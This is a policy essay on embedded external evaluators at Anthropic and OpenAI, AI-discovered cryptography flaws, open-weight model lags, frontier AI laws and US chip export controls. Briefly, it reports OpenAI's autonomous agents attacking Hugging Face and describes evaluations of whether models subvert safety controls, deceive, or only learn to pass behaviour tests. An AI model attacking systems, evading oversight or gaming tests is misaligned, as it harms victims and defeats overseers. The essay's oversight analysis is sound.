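For several years, outside groups mostly tested models shortly before release. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* says the company began giving outside groups early versions of its models with GPT-4, in 2023. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since then, 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, which METR could test without permission because the weights were public.

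Pre-release tests miss the risks of models that a company uses only internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models in early 2026. The access included raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

OpenAI's autonomous agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As with electric wiring, damage came first and closer inspection followed. In September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to "ongoing, employee-like access" for outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised something similar. The agreements that followed differ a good deal:

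| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models | Whether models try to subvert safety controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them within set categories | OpenAI can request them for confidential information | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |
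| Further limit on publishing | None reported, and Anthropic has no veto | Nothing learned from staff, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about internal-only models |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself decides whether material falls within the set categories. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or rivals, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions.

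In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Someone who had read only Anthropic's public report could not have made that judgment.

However, Anthropic heavily redacted the report on its research speed, telling METR that it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. In the exercise earlier in the year, METR reported no redactions that mattered to its conclusions beyond those it noted in the text.

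The restriction on Transluce looks more serious because the public will hear nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will examine at least one such model, and these models are the main reason to put evaluators inside a company. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

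NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that critics said the same of the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages, and that only two of the groups seem free to talk to staff. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

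*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes two further agreements. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. The research company Goodfire will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks is closer to contract work.

### Are the evaluators a real check?

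Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the bank supervisors who work inside large banks. The evaluators have similar access but less power, because a bank supervisor's employer can fine a bank or close it. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has, and that METR is too close to the people it assesses. By METR's own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

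Underwriters Laboratories was not independent either, since insurers paid for it, but insurers lost money whenever it missed a fault. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but it needs companies to keep giving it access, which could make it cautious in wording its findings. Its public disagreement over the July models is some evidence against that, though it is only one mild case.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes a problem that better contracts would not solve. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could verify. Companies report results on tests of good behaviour, but training may have taught the models only to pass those tests. Merrill's laboratory could heat a wire until the insulation burned, and any other laboratory could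 repeat the experiment. For AI, Hugging Face's policy chief Irene Solaiman warned that evaluators' methods are too inconsistent to compare and that repeating a test may require the model's weights, according to EconoTimes.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). This is an example of what can happen when very few people have the strongest models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always been there. The companies say the flaws are not an immediate threat to the public.

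The discoverers told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have not named the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Britain's cyber security agency learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The public first heard on 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA) warned of discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. A bank in Brazil or a phone company in Kenya would have known only what was public, unless its government had a similar channel.

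Software researchers who find a flaw usually tell the company that made the product and wait, often about 90 days, before they publish. That doesn't work for a flaw in a mathematical method, because no single maker can repair it and everyone who uses the method has to replace it.

Fortunately, NIST, the US standards agency, had published replacement methods in 2024. They were designed to resist future quantum computers, and the weaknesses do not affect them. Governments could therefore tell people what to switch to without telling attackers what was broken. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching several years from now, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027.

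The secrecy caused confusion. Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had published research on a theoretical quantum attack against the newer kind of cryptography. Readers could not tell whether the two were connected, and officials were advising an immediate move to the standards that the research seemed to question. The British agency's technology chief had to explain that the research and the warning were separate. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets before the companies and the government coordinated their statements.

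The companies argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and that other laboratories would have found them anyway. Two companies found such weaknesses separately, which supports the second argument. It also suggests that the secret won't last, because a third laboratory could do the same and might not report what it finds.

The NSA is also an awkward first recipient, because it both protects American networks and intercepts foreign communications. An agency that learned early that a code was broken could read other countries' messages until they switched codes. There is no published evidence that the NSA has done this, but outsiders would have no way to check.

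### How long before everyone has the capability?

In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and a former OpenAI board member, calls the period between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Toner argues that trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading will mostly fail, and that governments should use the buffer to prepare. For instance, if a leading model could help a beginner make a dangerous virus, governments could require synthetic DNA companies to screen orders before cheap models could give the same help.

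*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why buffers exist and why they end. Chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so the cost of training a model to a given standard keeps falling. This has an "access effect", in which more people can afford to reach that standard, and a "performance effect", in which everyone, including the biggest spender, gets a better model for the same money. The leader can therefore stay ahead even while its old capabilities spread.

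If a capability first costs C to train, and the cost falls by a factor of g each year, a developer with a budget of B can afford it after:

t = ln(C / B) / ln(g) years

Suppose the leader spends $1 billion and costs fall fourfold a year:

| Budget of the follower | Years until it can match the leader's first model |
|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.5 |
| $100 million | 1.7 |
| $10 million | 3.3 |

By the time the developer spending $100 million catches up with the first model, the leader's $1 billion buys ten times as much effective training as it did at the start.

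Open-weight models shorten the buffer for everyone else. If the $500 million developer publishes its weights, a criminal with $5,000 also has the capability after six months, because running a model costs far less than training one. The length of the buffer therefore depends on the richest developer willing to publish, however little money the user has. In spring 2026, DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

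Three to six months is very little time for the work defenders have to do. Even two of the world's most capable software companies, moving as fast as they can, may need until mid-2027 to replace their cryptography. Defenders probably have longer than DeepSeek's figure, because it compares released models and the weaknesses came from unreleased ones. But a hospital with one IT technician will also need more time than those companies.

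The buffer before a capability spreads is also shorter for people who learn of it late. Suppose a capability takes 12 months to spread, and its discoverers warn only their own government for the first four. Everyone else has eight months to prepare. The buffer helps only if a defence can be ready in time, and Pilz and colleagues accept that governments may need to step in to slow the spread of the most dangerous capabilities.

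### Who has rules for frontier developers?

Few governments can require an AI company to tell them anything about its strongest models. The main laws that do are:

| Law | Applies from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Test the most powerful general models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
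| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to New York's and California's, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in more than that in a day. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or $15 million for the same company. Illinois is the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

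These laws also differ in whether they cover models that a company uses only internally. The EU's rules apply mainly to models that a company offers on the European market. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so its law covers some of what an embedded evaluator would examine.

Most countries have no comparable law, and many have nobody in government who can test a model. Britain has skilled evaluators in its AI Security Institute but relies on companies to give them access voluntarily. Illinois, by contrast, will legally require companies to undergo audits by private firms.

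People in Chicago and Nairobi can use the same AI model, so a fault that a regulator in one city learns about usually matters in the other. With electricity, a faulty lamp in Chicago did not make a lamp in Nairobi more dangerous. Anyone can read the safety frameworks that American states make companies publish, but California keeps incident reports confidential and publishes only an anonymised annual summary. A Kenyan regulator could therefore learn of a fault a year late and without the name of the model.

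Countries without their own AI evaluators could adopt rules written elsewhere, as American towns adopted the national electrical code instead of writing their own. But that code rested on widely accepted tests, and few such tests exist for AI.

### Does keeping models in few hands make them safer?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can see what people ask it to do, cut off those who misuse it and withdraw the model if it misbehaves. None of this is possible once somebody has downloaded the weights. If the company keeps the model internal, even fewer can misuse it: only staff, intruders and the model itself.

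The cost is fewer people looking for faults. If each tester has an independent chance p of finding a particular fault, n testers find it with probability:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each outside tester has a 2% chance of finding the fault, six would have an 11% chance of finding it between them, and 500 would almost certainly find it. But six people inside the company, who can see the training data and question staff, might each have a 20% chance. Together they would find it 74% of the time, about as often as 66 outsiders. Oversight, like use, therefore varies in both breadth and depth, and a few people with deep access can make up for many missing outsiders. Restrictions like those on Apollo and Transluce reduce the depth of access, which is the only advantage such a small group has.

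The formula assumes that testers search independently, but six colleagues from one organisation probably share blind spots. That is a good reason to admit several organisations, as OpenAI has. More testers can also mean more attackers, because anyone who can probe a public model for faults can exploit the faults they find.

Concentration of power is harder to quantify. A handful of companies currently decide which dangers to look for, whom to tell and how much of the evidence to publish. People elsewhere have no say in these decisions, and defenders can't prepare for dangers they don't know about.

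Uneven access would do much less harm to oversight if information about dangers spread more widely than the models themselves. This partly happened in the cryptography case, where the public got advice without the method. But METR's redactions show how hard it can be to share information about dangers without also sharing capabilities, because evidence that AI research is speeding up can also show competitors how to speed up theirs.

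### Slowing the leaders down

If evaluators can't keep up, AI companies could slow down. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Cotra notes that by September both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

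Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which proposes a law for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would get rules that suit them and burden their rivals. Anthropic could meet such rules more easily than a start-up, though a threshold like New York's could exempt small companies.

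The proposed wait is shorter than the work it should allow time for. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI will take four months. METR estimates that the length of task models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, so it would more than double during that time.

A longer wait has a drawback if other companies don't adopt it too. One 90-day wait could use up between half and all of a three-to-six-month lead, and the most dangerous capabilities might then first appear at a company with no evaluators. The loss may be smaller than this, because a company's lead inside its own laboratory is probably longer than the public gap, and the company could still sell its new model during the wait.

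Others want to stop AI development instead of slowing it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. It has not become law, and it would bind only companies subject to U.S. jurisdiction.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed an international agreement on AI called the "Manchester Compact". Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek it, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). The compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that such principles should come before a British AI law.

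The part on disclosure could matter most for countries without evaluators. If it obliged governments to pass on incident reports and warnings, a regulator in Jakarta or Pretoria would no longer have to wait to hear about them from a newspaper or an ally. Indonesia and South Africa would have a say in the wording because they are G20 members. Malawi and Laos are not members, although Malawi belongs to the African Union, which has a seat. The G20 usually agrees on principles that members are free to ignore, and a disclosure rule would need the consent of both the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all the models it would cover.

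## What do gaps in chips, models and skills mean for the balance between countries?

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all the strongest AI models, but the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that this doesn't settle which countries will gain most from them. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studied three industrial revolutions and concluded that the country that spread a general-purpose technology most widely pulled ahead, even when a rival led the newest industries. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he explains that nearly every industry can use a general-purpose technology such as electricity.

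### The United States and Germany before 1914

Germany led several of the most advanced industries of the late nineteenth century. Its firms made most of the world's synthetic dyes, and by 1913 it sold nearly half of the world's exports of electrical goods. But the United States, not Germany, overtook Britain. By Angus Maddison's estimates, American income per person rose from 77% of Britain's in 1870 to 108% in 1913, while Germany's rose from 58% to 74%.

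Ding credits America's rise mainly to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which manufacturers used to make sewing machines, bicycles, farm equipment and other goods. American firms also applied basic chemical processes across many industries, although German chemists made the more famous discoveries. Ding traces this to "skill infrastructure", the schools and training programs that train large numbers of competent engineers as well as a few brilliant ones.

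The case is weaker than it first looks. Germany led in dyes and electrical generators and also grew fast, with income per person rising about 1.6% a year between 1870 and 1913, close to the American 1.8%. The United States also had more land and raw materials and a larger home market. Electricity explains little of the American lead by 1913, because electric motors supplied only a quarter of factory horsepower in 1909.

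### Does control of a leading sector decide?

The older theory is that a country rises by dominating a few new industries. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary that great powers became dominant through a "near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". Drezner has since reviewed Ding's book in a roundtable (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*) and agrees with Ding that scholars paid these sectors too much attention.

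Japan is the best test of the two theories. In the 1980s it dominated consumer electronics, and many people expected it to overtake the United States, but computers spread further through the American economy and Japan lost ground. David Kang, another reviewer, thinks Japan was simply too small to overtake the United States. China has four times America's population, so it would match the American economy with a quarter of the output per person.

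Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that China has further to go than Japan did at its peak. Japan's GDP reached 71% of America's and its GDP per person 85%, whereas China's GDP is now about 65%. But Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so a GDP of 71% implies 142% per person. The 85% probably comes from figures that adjust for high Japanese prices. Keeping to one basis at a time, and multiplying size by output per person to combine them, gives:

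| Relative to the United States | Size of economy | Output per person | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, early 1990s, market exchange rates | 0.71 | 1.42 | 1.01 |
| China now, market exchange rates | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Japan, early 1990s, adjusted for prices | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| China now, adjusted for prices | 1.3 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

China is far behind Japan's peak on the first basis and slightly past it on the second, so whether Ding's reply holds depends on which prices one uses.

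Drezner objects that the theory only works in hindsight, because nobody can tell in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose. That matters less for AI, which workers in most American occupations already use. Drezner also objects that few politicians will spend money now if the payoff takes decades, and this is harder to answer. Ding adds that policies to spread a technology help many people a little, while subsidies for one industry create a small group of winners with a strong incentive to lobby for more.

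Ding judged in 2024 that the United States was better placed than China to spread AI, because it had more software engineers across its economy and its firms had adopted more computing. Patents give a more mixed picture. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) identified about 877,000 American AI patents granted since 1976 and 652,000 Chinese ones granted since 2010. In China, AI patenting spread quickly from the first cities to many others, and private firms often cited patents from universities and state-owned companies. In the United States, it stayed in the established hubs, and university patents drew citations mostly from other academics. This suggests that knowledge of AI is less confined to a few places in China, but patents measure invention, so it doesn't show that Chinese firms use AI more. Chinese inventors also still relied more on recent American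 work than American inventors did on recent Chinese work.

### Who has the chips and the models?

The United States and China together host 86% of the world's data-centre capacity, according to Microsoft. InoSMI's *Разрыв особенно велик* (2026) ("The Gap Is Especially Large"), a Russian summary, attributes the data to an International Energy Agency estimate for mid-2025. The figure may be too high, since the two countries used about 70% of the electricity that data centres consumed in 2024, by the agency's count. It also covers all data centres, not only those with AI chips, and counts them by location, not by owner or user. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia, for example, and an American company can own a data centre in Ireland.

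Models are nearly as concentrated. In late 2025 only seven countries had a model among the world's top 200: the United States, China, France, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel. Microsoft estimated that China was less than six months behind the United States, and that Israel, the last of the seven, was 11 months behind.

The United Arab Emirates, Singapore, Norway and Ireland ranked near the top for AI use without a leading model of their own. This supports Ding's view that a country can widely adopt a technology it did not invent. But all four are rich and have good internet connections, and none is large enough to become a great power.

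### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

A country without its own frontier AI company can still run open-weight models, so how much it misses depends largely on how far these models trail the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached an open model's score on a general index. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

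The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Lags on the day of release vary a good deal:

| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. Barry estimates a lag of six to seven months in cyber skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably a better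 guide to what users would notice. All these estimates compare only released models.

It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of task they can complete. It also estimates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But METR's newer estimate for leading models is a doubling every 3.6 months, and at that rate open models would never catch up. Mozilla has an interest in the result because it promotes open software, but the larger problem is that trends fitted to a handful of models change with each release.

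### What if AI speeds up AI research?

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, two more of the reviewers, ask whether AI might break Ding's theory by driving its own spread. A simple calculation shows when a lead in models would outweigh wider use. If AI's usefulness doubles every D months, a leader L months ahead has AI that is 2^(L/D) times as useful:

| AI's usefulness doubles every | Advantage of a 3-month lead | Advantage of a 6-month lead |
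|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.09 times | 1.19 times |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.8 months | 3.2 times | 10 times |

Suppose the follower uses AI twice as widely as the leader. In the first row, it easily comes out ahead. In the second row, it comes out ahead if it is three months behind but not if it is six months behind. In the third row, it falls behind in both cases. So a lag of the same number of months matters more the faster AI improves, and an AI company that automated its own research could turn a modest lead into a decisive one.

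The first row is probably closest to the present, because the working time that Americans say AI saves them has grown far more slowly than the length of the tasks that models can complete. Anyone who can buy an American model has no lag, wherever they live. Countries that the seller refuses to serve do lag, as does everyone outside the company when it keeps its best model for internal use.

Chips would also become more important, because the number of AI researchers a country can run depends on its chips, much as its supply of human researchers depends on its universities. If AI does most of the research, control of one leading sector would matter much more than it did in the dye industry.

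### American controls on chips

The United States can restrict the supply of advanced AI chips because American companies design the best ones, and its rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology. It has limited sales to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let close allies buy freely, capped sales to most other countries, and kept China barred. It would also have restricted exports of the weights of the strongest closed models. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally withdraw most of it until this November.

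The older controls covered only chips shipped to China, so a Chinese company could rent the same chips in another country. The US government says Moonshot bought restricted Nvidia Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds to help train its models, according to Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, reported that the company was looking for chips in Europe by early November.

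A rule that took effect on 19 November closes much of this gap. BIS (2026), the US export-control agency, says the rule is meant to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get round the limits. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another arms-embargoed country. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one. Data centres already serving Chinese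 customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a licence.

Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia the same week, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At $4 per chip per hour, that money would have rented about 4,300 chips for a year, more than ten times the limit. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

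On Raschka's measure, slower releases would lengthen the lag even if each new model were as good when released. If a company's models start two months behind and come out every six months, it is five months behind on average. With a year between releases, the average is eight months. Ahmed (2026) gives a similar figure, up to nine months, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Other Chinese laboratories would fill some of the gaps, though the same rule applies to them.

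It is much too early to see any of this in the models. Chinese companies might make do with Huawei's chips, or find data centres whose operators don't check who their customers are. They also train their models on the answers of American ones, a method called distillation, which saves computing power. How far behind they are therefore depends partly on how well American companies detect distillation.

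Besides China, the rule now requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because Washington fears that buyers there will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt, so an American cloud company can build an AI data centre in Brazil and only has to report it, while a Brazilian company needs the US government's permission to build its own.

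### China's targets, and Chinese models in American companies

In August 2025 China's State Council, its cabinet, published the "AI Plus" plan, which calls for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan resembles Ding's advice because it concerns the whole economy, including science, industry and public services, and not just the companies that make models.

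The targets are hard to check because it is unclear whether they refer to people or devices. China's official internet survey found that 36.5% of the population used generative AI in mid-2025. If the 70% target refers to people, use would have to grow along a logistic curve with a growth parameter b of about 0.56 a year, assuming a ceiling of 100%. With the same ceiling, b has been 0.39 in the American survey since 2024. A target for devices could count every new phone with a built-in assistant, even if the owner never uses the assistant.

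Chinese models have also spread in the United States. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation of three companies that use them: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The firms chose Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports from the investigation that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and that an assistant built this way handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day.

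The committees' Republican chairmen compare this with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone equipment. Congress was warned about Huawei in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect the same pattern with AI. Chinese developers are selling at a loss with state support, some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models.

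The comparison only partly fits. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer, and a company that has downloaded a model under a permissive licence can keep using it. If Beijing cut off new versions, Airbnb's assistant would still answer customers, and its engineers could switch to an American model that is a few months behind. That would take work, but nobody would have to replace equipment on masts. The committees are more convincing when they warn that a model may contain behaviour that ordinary tests miss, and that companies often don't know which model is inside a product they buy.

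Under Ding's theory, this is a case of the United States gaining from a technology its rival made. Some in Congress want American alternatives anyway, and in September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

### What other governments are trying

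Many governments have started by buying chips. India's national AI programme rents more than 38,000 to researchers and start-ups for about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour each. The European Union has announced €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Leading American companies already use several times as many, so these schemes are unlikely to produce a frontier model. They could still help local firms adapt open-weight models, which takes far fewer chips.

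Other countries pay for access or accept it for free. In September 2025, Estonia began giving AI tools to about 20,000 upper-secondary pupils and training their teachers. In India, OpenAI offered a free year of its cheaper ChatGPT plan from November 2025, and Google gave away subscriptions through the phone company Jio. Both offers were sales campaigns, and the first free years were due to end last month. The number of Indians who now pay would be good evidence of how much they value the service. Estonia's plan is closer to Ding's recipe because it also trains teachers. By contrast, when the United States paid to connect schools to the internet, this brought no measurable gain in test scores.

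The World Bank uses the term "small AI" for cheap tools that do one job on ordinary devices. Mozilla describes one that lets East African farmers photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone, without a signal. A Māori broadcaster in New Zealand has built speech models for a language with almost no commercial market. With small AI, people don't have to pay for mobile data or wait for big companies to support their language, but a farmer can't use the cassava tool for other tasks, such as writing a letter to the bank.

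### What does renting AI cost a country?

Most countries will rent AI from abroad, and the price matters most where wages are low. American workers who use AI every week estimate that it saves them about 5.6% of their hours (2.2/39.2). At that rate, a $240-a-year subscription pays for itself if the worker earns more than about $4,300 a year (240 / 0.056). A worker earning $60,000 saves time worth about $3,400, of which the foreign supplier gets 7%. If the worker earns $5,000, the supplier gets 86%. Free versions avoid the fee, but a subscription price that is trivial in Norway can be prohibitive in Malawi.

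Importing electrical equipment left a country less dependent on foreign suppliers than renting AI from abroad does. A mill that bought a German motor in 1910 paid once and could keep using it after the First World War cut off trade with Germany, as long as somebody could repair it. An open-weight model on a local server can likewise keep running if trade is cut off. Even when foreigners owned the power station, as a German company did in Buenos Aires, the Argentine government could regulate its prices because it stood on Argentine soil, whereas foreign governments have much less control over a data centre in Texas.

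Renting a model over the internet is more like depending on foreign telegraph cables. British companies owned about two-thirds of the world's submarine cables in the 1890s, and in peacetime other countries got fast, reliable service without laying their own. During the Boer War, Britain censored messages on its cables to southern Africa, including those of neutral countries. Within hours of declaring war on Germany in August 1914, Britain cut Germany's Atlantic cables. Germany then sent some diplomatic messages over a route that ran through Britain, including the 1917 Zimmermann telegram, which offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. British codebreakers read it.

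An AI supplier, or its government, could cut off service, and a company that runs the model on its own servers can see what its customers ask. OpenAI and Anthropic already decline to serve China and Russia. But a country has more alternatives than Germany had in 1914. It can buy from rival companies in two countries that are unlikely to act together, and it can keep a copy of an open-weight model. If every foreign service stopped, it would lose perhaps three to ten months of progress, provided it had enough chips to run the model. Getting the chips is the hard part for Indonesia or Brazil, where a local company now needs an American licence to buy them.
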